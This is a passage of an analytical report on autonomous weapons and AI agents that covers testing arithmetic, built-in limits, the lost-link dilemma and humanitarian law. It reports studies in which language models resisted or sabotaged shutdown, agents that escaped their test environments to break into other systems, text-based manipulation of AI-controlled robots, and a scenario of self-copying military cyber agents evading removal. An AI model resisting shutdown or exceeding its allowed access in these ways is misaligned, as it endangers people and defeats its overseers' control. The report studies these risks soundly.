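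The imaginary drone from the first section, which learned to fly behind hills, is an intermediate case. It had a goal, because its reward depended on destroying targets, and a means, because it could choose its route. It had no real model of its crew, only a learned connection between open ground and lower scores. That was enough to make the crew lose control, but the drone could not have responded to a kind of recall order that was not in its training.

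Engineers could try to remove the incentive by giving the drone as many points for obeying a recall as it would have earned by flying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work by Soares and others that adjusts a program's goals in a similar way. At best, this made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to resist being switched off, but it also has no reason to protect the switch from damage.

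| System | Goal the operator can obstruct | Model of the operator or off switch | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser and autopilot | None in flight | None | Steering towards a matched object |
| Flight policy trained by reinforcement learning | The reward it learned to earn in the simulator | Patterns that affected its reward | Manoeuvres |
| General-purpose agent that plans missions | The mission in its instructions | Broad knowledge of people, orders and computers | Whatever tools and weapons people connect to it |

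### Agents that plan missions

A general-purpose AI agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out tasks over many steps by writing code and using other software. The model's training data contain a great deal about operators, chains of command and off switches. Connecting such an agent to weapons could therefore supply everything the small drone lacks.

The American armed forces want software for a role that such agents could fill. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for an *orchestrator*, a program that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into tasks for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, one of the organisers, said commanders should be able to use plain language instead of clicking through menus, and that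 the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon announced in November that it had advanced the programme, which lets one operator direct a mixed fleet.

An orchestrator can use a language model for only a small part of its work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI had joined two companies competing to build voice-controlled swarm software. Two anonymous sources said its technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets. Such a translator can cause a wrong attack, for example by dropping the second half of "destroy the launchers but leave the bridge", but it is not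 given a mission that an abort order would interrupt.

In a demonstration by the American company Scout AI, described by TechSpot, someone entered a command and a language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission. It delegated parts of the plan to models about a tenth of its size on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and the software cleared one of them to detonate its charge on an unarmed truck. No person intervened in real time. The demonstration did not test what the models would do if someone tried to recall the drones mid-mission.

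Large models plan and delegate partly because they are too slow to steer a machine directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimated that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second. The language models tested produced one every two and a half to five seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to give the models time to answer, none got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. The models did much better when they only told the robot where to go and a separate, trained controller moved its legs.

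By November, newer models could do considerably more. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine.

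Playground, a company that ranks robot-control programs, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that capabilities on its index rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. General language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every program designed specifically for robots. These models are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, also lists delays and reliability as current limits, but says AI agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot.

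These tests measure whether a model can operate a machine, which it would need to do to resist its own side, but not whether it would try to. Slow reactions matter less for a weapon than for a robot that has to keep its balance, because an agent that needs five seconds to choose a drone's next target can leave the flying to the drone's autopilot.

### Do such agents resist being stopped?

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made this rarer in simulation but did not end it. The trials with the real robot show that the behaviour can occur on a physical machine, but ten are too few to estimate how often.

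The reason for this resistance is disputed. Google DeepMind researchers who study the inner workings of AI models examined one model's behaviour in an earlier Palisade test, which took place entirely on computers. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to the model's misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance stopped when the researchers stated clearly that obeying a shutdown had priority.

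That remedy may not work for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that resistance varied widely between models and depended strongly on how the instructions were worded. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer gives a model general instructions before the user's request and where an army would naturally put its standing orders.

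If DeepMind's explanation is right, an agent could resist without having an instinct for survival. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Similarly, an agent ordered to destroy a bridge can't do so if it is recalled first. The people on the bridge are in the same danger whether the agent is protecting itself or its mission, but the difference matters to engineers because they can rewrite ambiguous orders more easily than they can remove a drive for self-preservation.

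In the experiments, the models also had access to the mechanism meant to stop them. A weapon's designers don't have to allow this. If an agent plans the drones' flights but has no access to their abort system, its preferences about shutdown matter much less.

However, keeping an agent within its limits can be difficult. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Gordon (2026) reports that in summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left the environments where the companies were testing their hacking skills and broke into other organisations' systems. Gordon asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping in the same way, and argues that this is already happening, citing the strike in Zaporizhzhia. The strike is not an example of an escape, because by the investigators' account the drone flew where its operators had sent it. The break-ins are better evidence for her worry, because those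 agents went beyond what the testers had intended.

### Captured weapons

A weapon can also attack its own side because an enemy has taken over its radio link, or because an insider, such as an officer with valid passwords, has sent it a false order. Retraining the software would do little to prevent either. The owners need secure radio links and strict rules about who can give orders, and may want two people to approve the most dangerous orders.

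Protecting a weapon against false orders can make it harder to stop. If a drone accepts an abort order only with a valid code, and interference garbles the code, the drone rejects a genuine order and continues its attack. If it accepts any abort order, the enemy can send one too. For most attack drones, accepting a false order to stop is the safer mistake, because the army usually loses only the chance to hit one target, while a false order to attack could kill people on its own side. Designers can therefore make an order to stop easier to give than an order to attack, although an enemy who learns of this will take advantage of it.

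General-purpose agents have a further weakness because they take instructions in ordinary language. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes experiments in which researchers used text alone to get several AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, even though the robots had refused openly malicious commands. Engineers can check every order a conventional drone accepts, because the list is short and the format is fixed, but they can't list every input that might lead a language model to act dangerously.

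### An industrial accident, or something worse?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a physical weapon that escaped its users' control could do only limited harm, because it depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They conclude that a single rogue weapon is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. The robot tests of November support them for now, since robots that can't load a dishwasher are unlikely to be able to rearm themselves.

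Dubber and Lazar worry more about military cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. Such an agent could copy itself. If one copy became two after an hour and the number kept doubling every hour, there would be about a million after 20 hours, and removing 99 percent of them would set the agent back by less than seven hours. A real agent would spread less regularly, because a large model needs powerful computers. Dubber and Lazar concede that running one model across many distant machines would be slow and difficult, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

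States would have reasons to build such agents and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water. A government could coerce its opponents by threatening these services. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the country's leadership, which Dubber and Lazar compare to the "dead hand" systems proposed for nuclear weapons. They expect rivalry to push states to field the agents before testing them fully. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

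One objection is that AI agents are too unreliable to work for long without people. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travel in labelled, standard formats, whereas a drone has to interpret smoke and shadows. They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt to what it found. These cases show how far simple code can spread, but not that an agent would survive a determined effort to remove it. The break-ins of summer 2026 weaken the objection further, because the agents involved dealt with unfamiliar systems outside their tests.

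Another objection is that defenders would notice such large programs moving between networks. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. They don't expect a treaty to solve the problem either, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't prove what it has without revealing the software flaws its weapon relies on.

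A thief who copies a cyber agent, unlike one who steals a drone, can also run as many copies as their computers allow, and the owner may not notice the theft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the U.S. National Security Agency had developed, and the tools spread quickly among criminals. Dubber and Lazar fear that a military agent could spread in the same way, since a thief could rebuild it from the model's parameters alone.

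Other writers consider the physical weapons themselves extremely dangerous. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* (Dresp-Langley, 2023) calls machines that can kill without human control "an unprecedented threat to humankind". In *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026), the charity Action on Armed Violence warns that people may soon be unable to understand or control AI weapons.

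The logistics argument is a good answer to the fear that one machine, or even one fleet, might fight on indefinitely. If a fault in shared software sent 1,000 drones with one explosive charge each against the wrong targets, they could cause 1,000 explosions, but people would have to recharge and rearm them before a second wave. Such an accident could still kill a very large number of people, as some industrial accidents have. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

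A physical weapon can also do harm out of proportion to its explosive if a mistaken attack starts a war, or if the weapon is nuclear. Dubber and Lazar, who treat the nuclear case separately, note that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. They argue that physical controls and human overrides can limit the danger.

An orchestrator, the program that directs a drone fleet, blurs the distinction between cyber agents and physical weapons. It can run on a server, where someone can copy or hack it, but the drones it directs carry explosives. An agent that gained control of the program could use only the drones that people had already armed and made ready. At present that limit is useful mainly because people still do the arming, so an army that also automated its depots would weaken it.

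The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the emphasis on such scenarios. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Jacobin, he argues that debates about a future AI doomsday should not obscure the fact that AI-directed weapons are already killing people with minimal human oversight. No public report describes one of these weapons resisting an order to stop.

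## Testing, and limits built into the weapon

An army can look for a weapon's faults before using it, and can build in limits that reduce the harm from any faults it misses. Neither safeguard depends on a supervisor noticing a mistake in the last few seconds.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object in a fraction *p* of its flights, and no flight's result affects another's. The chance that it completes *n* test flights without a wrong attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want enough flights that a bad drone is unlikely to pass by luck. For a confidence level of *C*, the number of flights they need, all without a failure, is

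n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 percent confidence that wrong attacks happen on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, testers need 2,995 flights without a wrong attack (ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), rounded up).

| Wrong attacks are rarer than | Flights needed for 95% confidence | Flights needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
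| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A drone that fails once in 1,000 flights on average has a 5 percent chance of passing the 2,995-flight test. The 95 percent is therefore the chance that the test rejects such a drone, not the chance that a drone that passed is safe. One wrong attack during the test raises the number of flights needed to about 4,740.

Most small attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, which makes such a test expensive. Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Germany planned to buy 4,350 HX-2 attack drones from Helsing, with simulators and training equipment, for €267.7 million. That is about €61,500 per drone, so 2,995 live attacks would cost about €184 million and use up more than two thirds of the order. Testers can save drones by breaking off each dive before impact, or by carrying the recognition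 software on a reusable aircraft, but either method tests less of the weapon.

Armies usually have far fewer test results. The HX-2 drone scored 17 hits in 17 launches at a German training area in October 2025, according to Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. With 95 percent confidence, that result shows only that the drone misses less than about one time in six. In Ukraine, the HX-2 reached its target in 5 of 14 missions, according to German defence ministry information that Politico saw. Most of the failures came from technical problems, such as unstable video and trouble acquiring targets, rather than from Russian countermeasures.

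Helsing replied that so few missions can't support a reliable conclusion. They do give only a rough figure, since 5 successes in 14 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. But they are enough to rule out the rate seen in the trials, because a drone that succeeded 90 percent of the time would have roughly a one in a million chance of doing so badly. Either the conditions at the front or the drones themselves differed from those in the trials. In a newer trial in Lithuania in May 2026, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* asks whether it could do the same under the jamming at the Ukrainian front.

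All these figures are for hits on intended targets, so they don't show how often the drone would attack a bus. Army video of the German trials showed drones diving at a truck-sized target on a range. To measure false matches, testers would have to put tractors, buses and excavators on the range and count how many the drone picked as targets.

### Weather, enemies and updates

The formula holds only if conditions in war resemble those in the test. Suppose a drone never fails in summer, so it passes all 2,995 summer test flights. In the war, 5 percent of its flights take place in falling snow, where it attacks the wrong object on one flight in 20. Its overall failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, two and a half times the rate that the test was supposed to rule out.

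The U.S. Army was reminded of this in July 2026, when it took 9,700 soldiers and many new AI and uncrewed systems to the Mojave Desert for ten days. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes temperatures near 43 °C, overheated servers and batteries that would not charge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. The sun forced down an Anduril drone, and its operator said a gust of wind could push it into a hillside. These faults were embarrassing, but they did less harm in California than they would have in combat.

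An enemy can make a rare failure common by creating the conditions that cause it. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a shed for a rocket launcher only when a certain pattern of netting covers the roof, and 1 shed in 10,000 has such netting. Testers would probably never see one. An enemy who discovers the fault can put the netting on every empty shed in the valley, and the drone will then waste most of its flights on sheds, although nobody has changed its software. The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to work against adaptive opponents, so testers can have a team play the enemy, but that team will find only the tricks it thinks of.

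Strictly speaking, the count of test flights goes back to zero whenever engineers change the software, because the earlier flights tested the old version. At 20 flights a day, 2,995 flights take 150 days, so a company that updated its software every week would never finish the test. Anduril says its teams in the field "push software updates in real time", according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

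In practice, engineers can reuse some of the old evidence by running recordings from earlier flights through the new version overnight and looking for changes in its output. This works well for recognition, where the software only has to label a picture, but badly for manoeuvre, because the opponent in a recording can't react when the new version turns left instead of right.

In June 2026 the White House ordered a rapid revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A week later, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing.

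### What driverless cars can and can't teach

Driverless cars are the closest civilian comparison, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers, who then had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless taxis have since covered a similar distance, because their trips with paying passengers also serve as tests.

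Weapons can't collect data this way. A taxi drives the same streets thousands of times, and its operator keeps the recordings and reports the crashes, whereas an attack drone flies once and usually destroys its recording. Weapons also face opponents who gain from making them fail, a problem taxis mostly don't have.

Serious faults in self-driving cars have appeared even after extensive driving. The American company Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by December 2025, when the company recalled its driving software because its cars had passed school buses that had stopped for children.

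In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) calls such hidden faults latent failure modes and argues that only real-world testing reveals them. She warns that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She also considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, because its output varies unpredictably and it can't reliably check itself. She recommends physical test ranges and shared testing standards rather than a ban.

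There is a strong case for testing weapons on ranges, because a simulator contains only what its engineers put into it. But range tests can't provide years of ordinary use, which is the driverless car's main advantage. The nearest equivalent for a weapon would be to fly it for months without its explosive and record what it would have attacked. This would show how often it mistakes farm vehicles for targets, but not how it responds to an enemy's tricks, which the enemy would have no reason to reveal during a trial.

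### Failures in trials, 2025 and 2026

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed U.S. Navy boat out of a Californian harbour when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated. According to an extract from Manson's book on Project Maven, in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), the boat had gone into autonomous mode, in which it had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, while it was still on the tow rope. It swerved from side to side, capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water. Then, for unclear reasons, it turned and came back towards him at speed. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third crew pulled the man out. The incident lasted about three minutes, and the captain had no means of taking control of the uncrewed boat during that time.

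The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. In Manson's account, an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures also contributed. These accounts can all be true, because well-designed software would not let one mistaken message start a boat under tow.

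Weeks later, according to Reuters, an uncrewed boat stalled during another naval test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second uncrewed boat hit it in the side, flew over its deck and landed in the water.

Aircraft had similar trouble. In November 2025 an Anduril Altius drone fell 8,000 feet (about 2,400 metres) to the ground during an Air Force test in Florida, and another spiralled down soon after. Virtus, an attack drone made by the German company Stark, failed twice in a German army trial that autumn. One drone veered off course, and its battery caught fire before the wreckage came down in a wood, according to The Jerusalem Post. Virtus then missed both its strikes in Kenya. Stark replied that the exercises were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and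 German army trials*.

In April 2026 the YFQ-42A, an American combat drone, crashed shortly after take-off. Its maker, General Atomics, traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance, and changed the software before flying again in May (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). Simulator tests can easily miss this kind of fault, because if the simulated aircraft has the same wrong weight as the autopilot, the simulated flight goes well.

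Nearly all of these failures came from ordinary problems with batteries, weights, modes and mistaken messages, rather than from target recognition. Several would have been deadly with an explosive on board. Manson notes that the Navy programme was not yet ready to put live ammunition on an uncrewed boat.

The list does not show how often such machines fail, because companies seldom publish the number of successful tests. Anduril calls the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote in a post quoted by The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, arguing that failure is how engineers learn. That is a fair defence of failed tests, but it does little to justify describing the Altius as battle-ready, as Anduril had done.

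### Limits on area and time

If tests can't show that a recogniser is good enough, an army can give it fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose a drone's recogniser has a false-match rate of 2 percent and makes its errors independently. If the drone passes 100 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, or 87 percent

If it passes only 10, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18, or 18 percent. On a road with five vehicles a minute, cutting the search from 20 minutes to 2 achieves this reduction without any improvement in the recogniser.

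Real errors are not fully independent. If half the vehicles are the same model of tractor, the drone may falsely match all of them or none. At the same average error rate, this makes at least one false match less likely, but when false matches do occur, there are likely to be many more of them.

An area limit is simple to build. Before the flight, someone draws a boundary on a map, and the software blocks any attack outside it. According to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), a Swedish drone in a NATO-backed project recently chose and struck its own target, but it relied on a map that a person had drawn.

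The boundary is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. Suppose the drone's estimate of the target's position has a standard deviation of 50 metres. If the drone attacks only objects that appear to be at least 100 metres inside the boundary, it will hit an object that is really outside at most about 2 percent of the time. In a square one kilometre on each side, that margin leaves a usable square 800 metres on each side, or 64 percent of the area. An enemy may also notice where the attacks stop and park just outside the boundary.

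Time limits need only a clock, so they work without a radio link. In the ceasefire example, software that forbade attacks more than 15 minutes after launch would have prevented the strike at 12.20. But a drone flying at 25 metres per second needs 20 minutes to reach a target area 30 kilometres away, so the same limit would prevent it from attacking there. Its users would have to set a longer limit and accept that their information about the area will be older when the drone arrives.

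Neither limit helps if people choose the wrong place. According to the investigators, the operators of the drone in Zaporizhzhia limited it to one petrol station, a small area but one where it should never have been sent.

### Limits on target types and on doubtful matches

A weapon can also carry a list of the types of object it may attack. The Harpy, for example, attacks only radars that are transmitting, so it would not attack a tractor. Suppose a drone with a camera mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for targets when it may attack any military vehicle, including lorries, but 0.1 percent when it may attack only tanks. Restricting it to tanks then reduces the chance of at least one false match among 100 civilian vehicles from 87 percent to about 10 percent. However, the drone can no longer attack enemy lorries, and an enemy who works out the rule will use them to move ammunition.

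The wording of the list matters, because a weapon programmed to "attack any vehicle except ambulances" will treat an unfamiliar vehicle as a target, whereas one programmed to "attack only tanks" will leave it alone. A list of target types also doesn't account for a target's condition. The commander of a Ukrainian crew told DW (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026) that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself but can't tell whether one has already been destroyed. A burnt-out tank may therefore remain a permitted target while medics are pulling people out of it.

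A drone can be built to attack only when its confidence that a target is military exceeds a set threshold. With the invented recogniser used earlier, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the false-match rate from 2 percent to 0.05 percent. The chance of at least one false match among 100 civilian vehicles falls from 87 percent to 5 percent. But the drone also misses half the military vehicles instead of one in twenty. Its users therefore need about twice as many flights for the same number of hits, and the extra flights pass more civilian vehicles.

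Designers could also require the drone to confirm a target over several video frames. That filters out flickers and glare, but an excavator with its arm stretched out still looks like a gun after thirty frames. A view from another side helps more than thirty frames from the same side, but it takes time and drains the battery. The larger weakness is that confidence scores can stay high under distribution shift, when the drone's inputs differ from its training data and it should not attack.

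### A simple monitor over the learned controller

Nobody can read the rules inside a trained network, but engineers can pair it with a small, readable program called a monitor. When the network proposes a movement or an attack, the monitor checks a few conditions, such as position, height and time since launch. If any condition fails, the monitor switches control to a simple backup program that turns the drone round or makes it climb. Testers then only have to prove that the monitor catches the network's errors, rather than that the network never makes any.

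Crewed F-16s have had a monitor like this since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved pilots who had passed out. The U.S. Air Force has also tested rules that keep an AI pilot inside set limits.

A monitor has to step in early enough for the backup to work. A drone that banks at 45 degrees in level flight turns in a circle of radius

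r = v² / g

where *v* is its speed and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second the radius is 64 metres. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025) gives the HX-2's final speed as 220 kilometres per hour, or 61 metres per second, and at that speed the radius is about 380 metres. A fast drone heading straight for the boundary must therefore start turning 380 metres before it, plus whatever distance it covers while the monitor is reacting. In a one-kilometre square, it would spend most of its time being turned round.

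A monitor can check only what it can measure. It can confirm that the drone is inside the permitted area, but it would need its own recogniser to confirm that the object below is a launcher. It should also have its own sensors, because if it shares the network's, a jammer that misleads the network will mislead the monitor too.

Simple rules can also cause accidents. A boat programmed to keep 80 metres away from everything pulled on a tow rope until another boat capsized. The rule is sensible at sea, and an inspector would probably have approved it.

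### Abort orders and self-neutralisation

An abort order lets people use knowledge that the weapon doesn't have, such as news of a ceasefire. It needs a working link, a drone that can still turn away and someone able to send it. In the harbour accident, the man in most danger had no controls. The Navy programme later added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands, and made the boats display their current mode prominently. These changes cost little, and a test in which someone on the tow boat asked "how do I stop it?" might have led to them sooner.

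Stopping is not always safe either. A car can pull over, but a boat drifts when it stops and an aircraft falls. In May 2025 the U.S. Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when more than a dozen of them rejected their inputs and shut down to idle, as they were presumably designed to do. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked through the night to tow them to shore.

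*Self-neutralisation* means that the weapon makes its own explosive harmless, for instance by cutting the power to the fuse after a set time. In self-destruction, the weapon blows itself up. Designers of land mines have used both for decades. One international rule for mines scattered from aircraft or artillery allows no more than 10 percent to remain after 30 days. It also requires a backup, usually a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to work 99 percent of the time. To show that by trial, testers need 299 mines in a row to pass without a failure. They could reasonably do this in a week, and they don't have to account for an enemy adapting, because the battery runs down whatever the enemy does.

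The choice between self-destructing and disarming is harder for drones. A drone that blows itself up over a town drops fragments on it, while one that disarms itself and lands leaves its computer and software for the enemy to recover. Even a drone without a working warhead can start a fire. According to The Daily Upside, an interceptor drone that crashed during a test in Oregon in August 2025 started a fire that burned 22 acres (about nine hectares).

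### The dilemma of the lost link

Someone has to decide before take-off what a drone will do if it loses radio contact. An enemy can use a jammer to defeat a drone that responds by flying home, landing or disarming itself, but nobody can recall one that continues its mission without contact.

A drone's software cannot determine from the loss of a signal alone why it was lost. An enemy may be jamming the signal, the crew may be dead, or the drone may have flown behind a hill, as drones did in the Mojave exercise. Engineers can program the drone to continue only while a permission signal keeps arriving every few seconds, or to continue until a stop order arrives. Jamming stops the drone under the first rule but lets it continue under the second.

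Which is better depends on how often the crew would have called off the attack. Call that share *q*. Using the values from the off-switch example, where a right attack is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 20, continuing is worth

(1 − q) × 10 − q × 20

This is positive as long as *q* is below one third, which allows many wrong attacks. If the users count the harm of a wrong attack as 990 instead of 20, *q* has to be below 1 percent. The same army could reasonably tell its drones to continue over empty sea and to stop over a town. The calculation only puts numbers on a judgement people have to make anyway about how much a stranger's life counts against a missed tank.

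It also leaves out the enemy's response. Once an enemy learns that a drone stops when jammed, he will jam every flight, and an army that loses all its drones this way will be tempted to let them continue when jammed. Jamming then gains the enemy less, but if he still jams, for example to protect himself against ordinary piloted drones, the army can't recall its own drones, which puts bystanders at risk.

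Helsing's HX-2 uses a compromise between the two. According to DW, the drone's AI can propose a target, but a pilot has to confirm it before the drone flies on by itself. If the drone then loses radio contact, it still hits what the pilot aimed it at, Euromaidan Press reports. Jamming near the front has repeatedly cut operators' contact with Helsing's drones, according to RBC-Ukraine.

The compromise works better if the drone is close to its target when the pilot confirms. From 500 metres away the drone needs 8 seconds to strike, but from five kilometres it needs 82, long enough for a bus to pull up. A designer could add a time limit, so that the drone breaks off if it has not struck within, say, 15 seconds of losing contact. An enemy could then save a tank by jamming from further away, but would need a stronger jammer.

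Weapons connected to their operators by cable, such as a ship's gun or a drone that trails optical fibre, hardly face this dilemma. For other weapons, a more robust link makes lost contact rarer but doesn't settle what the weapon should do when it happens.

### Which limits an owner can remove

Some of these limits are already in service and others exist mainly in tests and proposals. Most are set in software, which the weapon's owner can usually change.

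| Limit | Status at the end of 2026 | How an owner could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | In use, at least in tests | Draw a larger boundary |
| Time | Battery life limits every small drone; a shorter limit is a software setting | Change the setting; the battery's limit remains |
| Target types | In use, for example on the Harpy | Change the list, unless the sensor can detect only one type |
| Refusal at low confidence | Common in recognition software; armies rarely publish their thresholds | Change one number |
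| Separate monitor | In use against ground collisions; tested on AI pilots; a proposal for the choice of target | Switch it off, unless it runs on locked hardware |
| Abort | In use on supervised weapons; absent from the Zaporizhzhia drone | Make the software ignore the order, or leave out the receiver |
| Self-neutralisation | In use in some mines; an option for drones | Change a software timer; a battery that runs down needs new hardware |

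These limits are easy to remove, which is partly an advantage. A crew that moves from open country to the edge of a town needs to shrink the operating area and raise the threshold for attack that afternoon, and can't send the drones back to the factory to do it. But a crew under pressure can use the same menu to expand the area and lower the threshold. The owner can also delete the step in the program that requires a pilot's confirmation.

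Limits built into hardware take longer to remove. Engineers can put the monitor on its own chip with memory that nobody can rewrite, or run the wire to the fuse through a mechanical timer. A skilled workshop could still replace the chip or bypass the timer, but only one drone at a time, whereas a software update can reach a thousand drones overnight. But if the locked rule turns out to be wrong, as the 80-metre rule was on a tow rope, someone has to open every weapon to correct it.

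Removing or relaxing a limit also means that the old test results no longer apply. Suppose a drone passes 2,995 test flights with a match threshold of 0.95, and a unit short of targets then lowers the threshold to 0.5. In the invented example, this raises the false-match rate fortyfold, and no one has tested the drone at the new setting. An inspector would need a tamper-proof record of the settings on each flight to detect the change, because the airframe, camera and certificate would all be the same.

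## International law and the attempt at a treaty

An army can switch off most of the technical limits on its own weapons, so many states want a treaty that would require armies to keep those limits on. Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon, but they disagree about whether that law is enough.

### Judging an attack before anyone knows the target

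Three rules matter most here. *Distinction* permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or on fighters who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precautions* require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if she learns the target is protected.

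A gunner who can see a tank applies these rules to that tank, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object it will strike. The ICRC therefore argues that she has to judge every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active, and allow for any change she can reasonably foresee, such as a school day ending.

The result depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a drone is authorised to destroy any tank in a district, where there are three. Two stand in empty fields, and the third is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 12 patients. If the whole flight is a single attack, the commander can weigh 12 deaths against three tanks. If each strike is a separate attack, she has to justify 12 deaths for one tank.

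The ICRC takes the second view, while acknowledging that lawyers disagree. It also holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment a person can make the legal judgement. Several existing rules on attacks similarly apply to mines when a soldier lays them, rather than when somebody steps on them.

A commander can judge every possible strike only if there are few kinds to consider. A drone that may attack six types of vehicle in five kinds of surroundings, by day or by night, gives its commander 60 combinations to judge. If she limits it to tanks on open ground in daylight, she has only one combination to judge.

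The law doesn't require certainty about a target. An artillery officer may fire although some shells go astray, and a pilot who reasonably mistakes a lorry for a launcher has not committed a crime. Taken literally, the ICRC's standard is stricter and would rule out every weapon with a recogniser, since a false match is always possible. No treaty sets a maximum error rate. Using the recogniser in the valley, which was wrong in about two matches out of three, would surely be unlawful, because a commander who knows that figure can't claim to be aiming at military objectives. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a recogniser that was wrong in one match out of 500.

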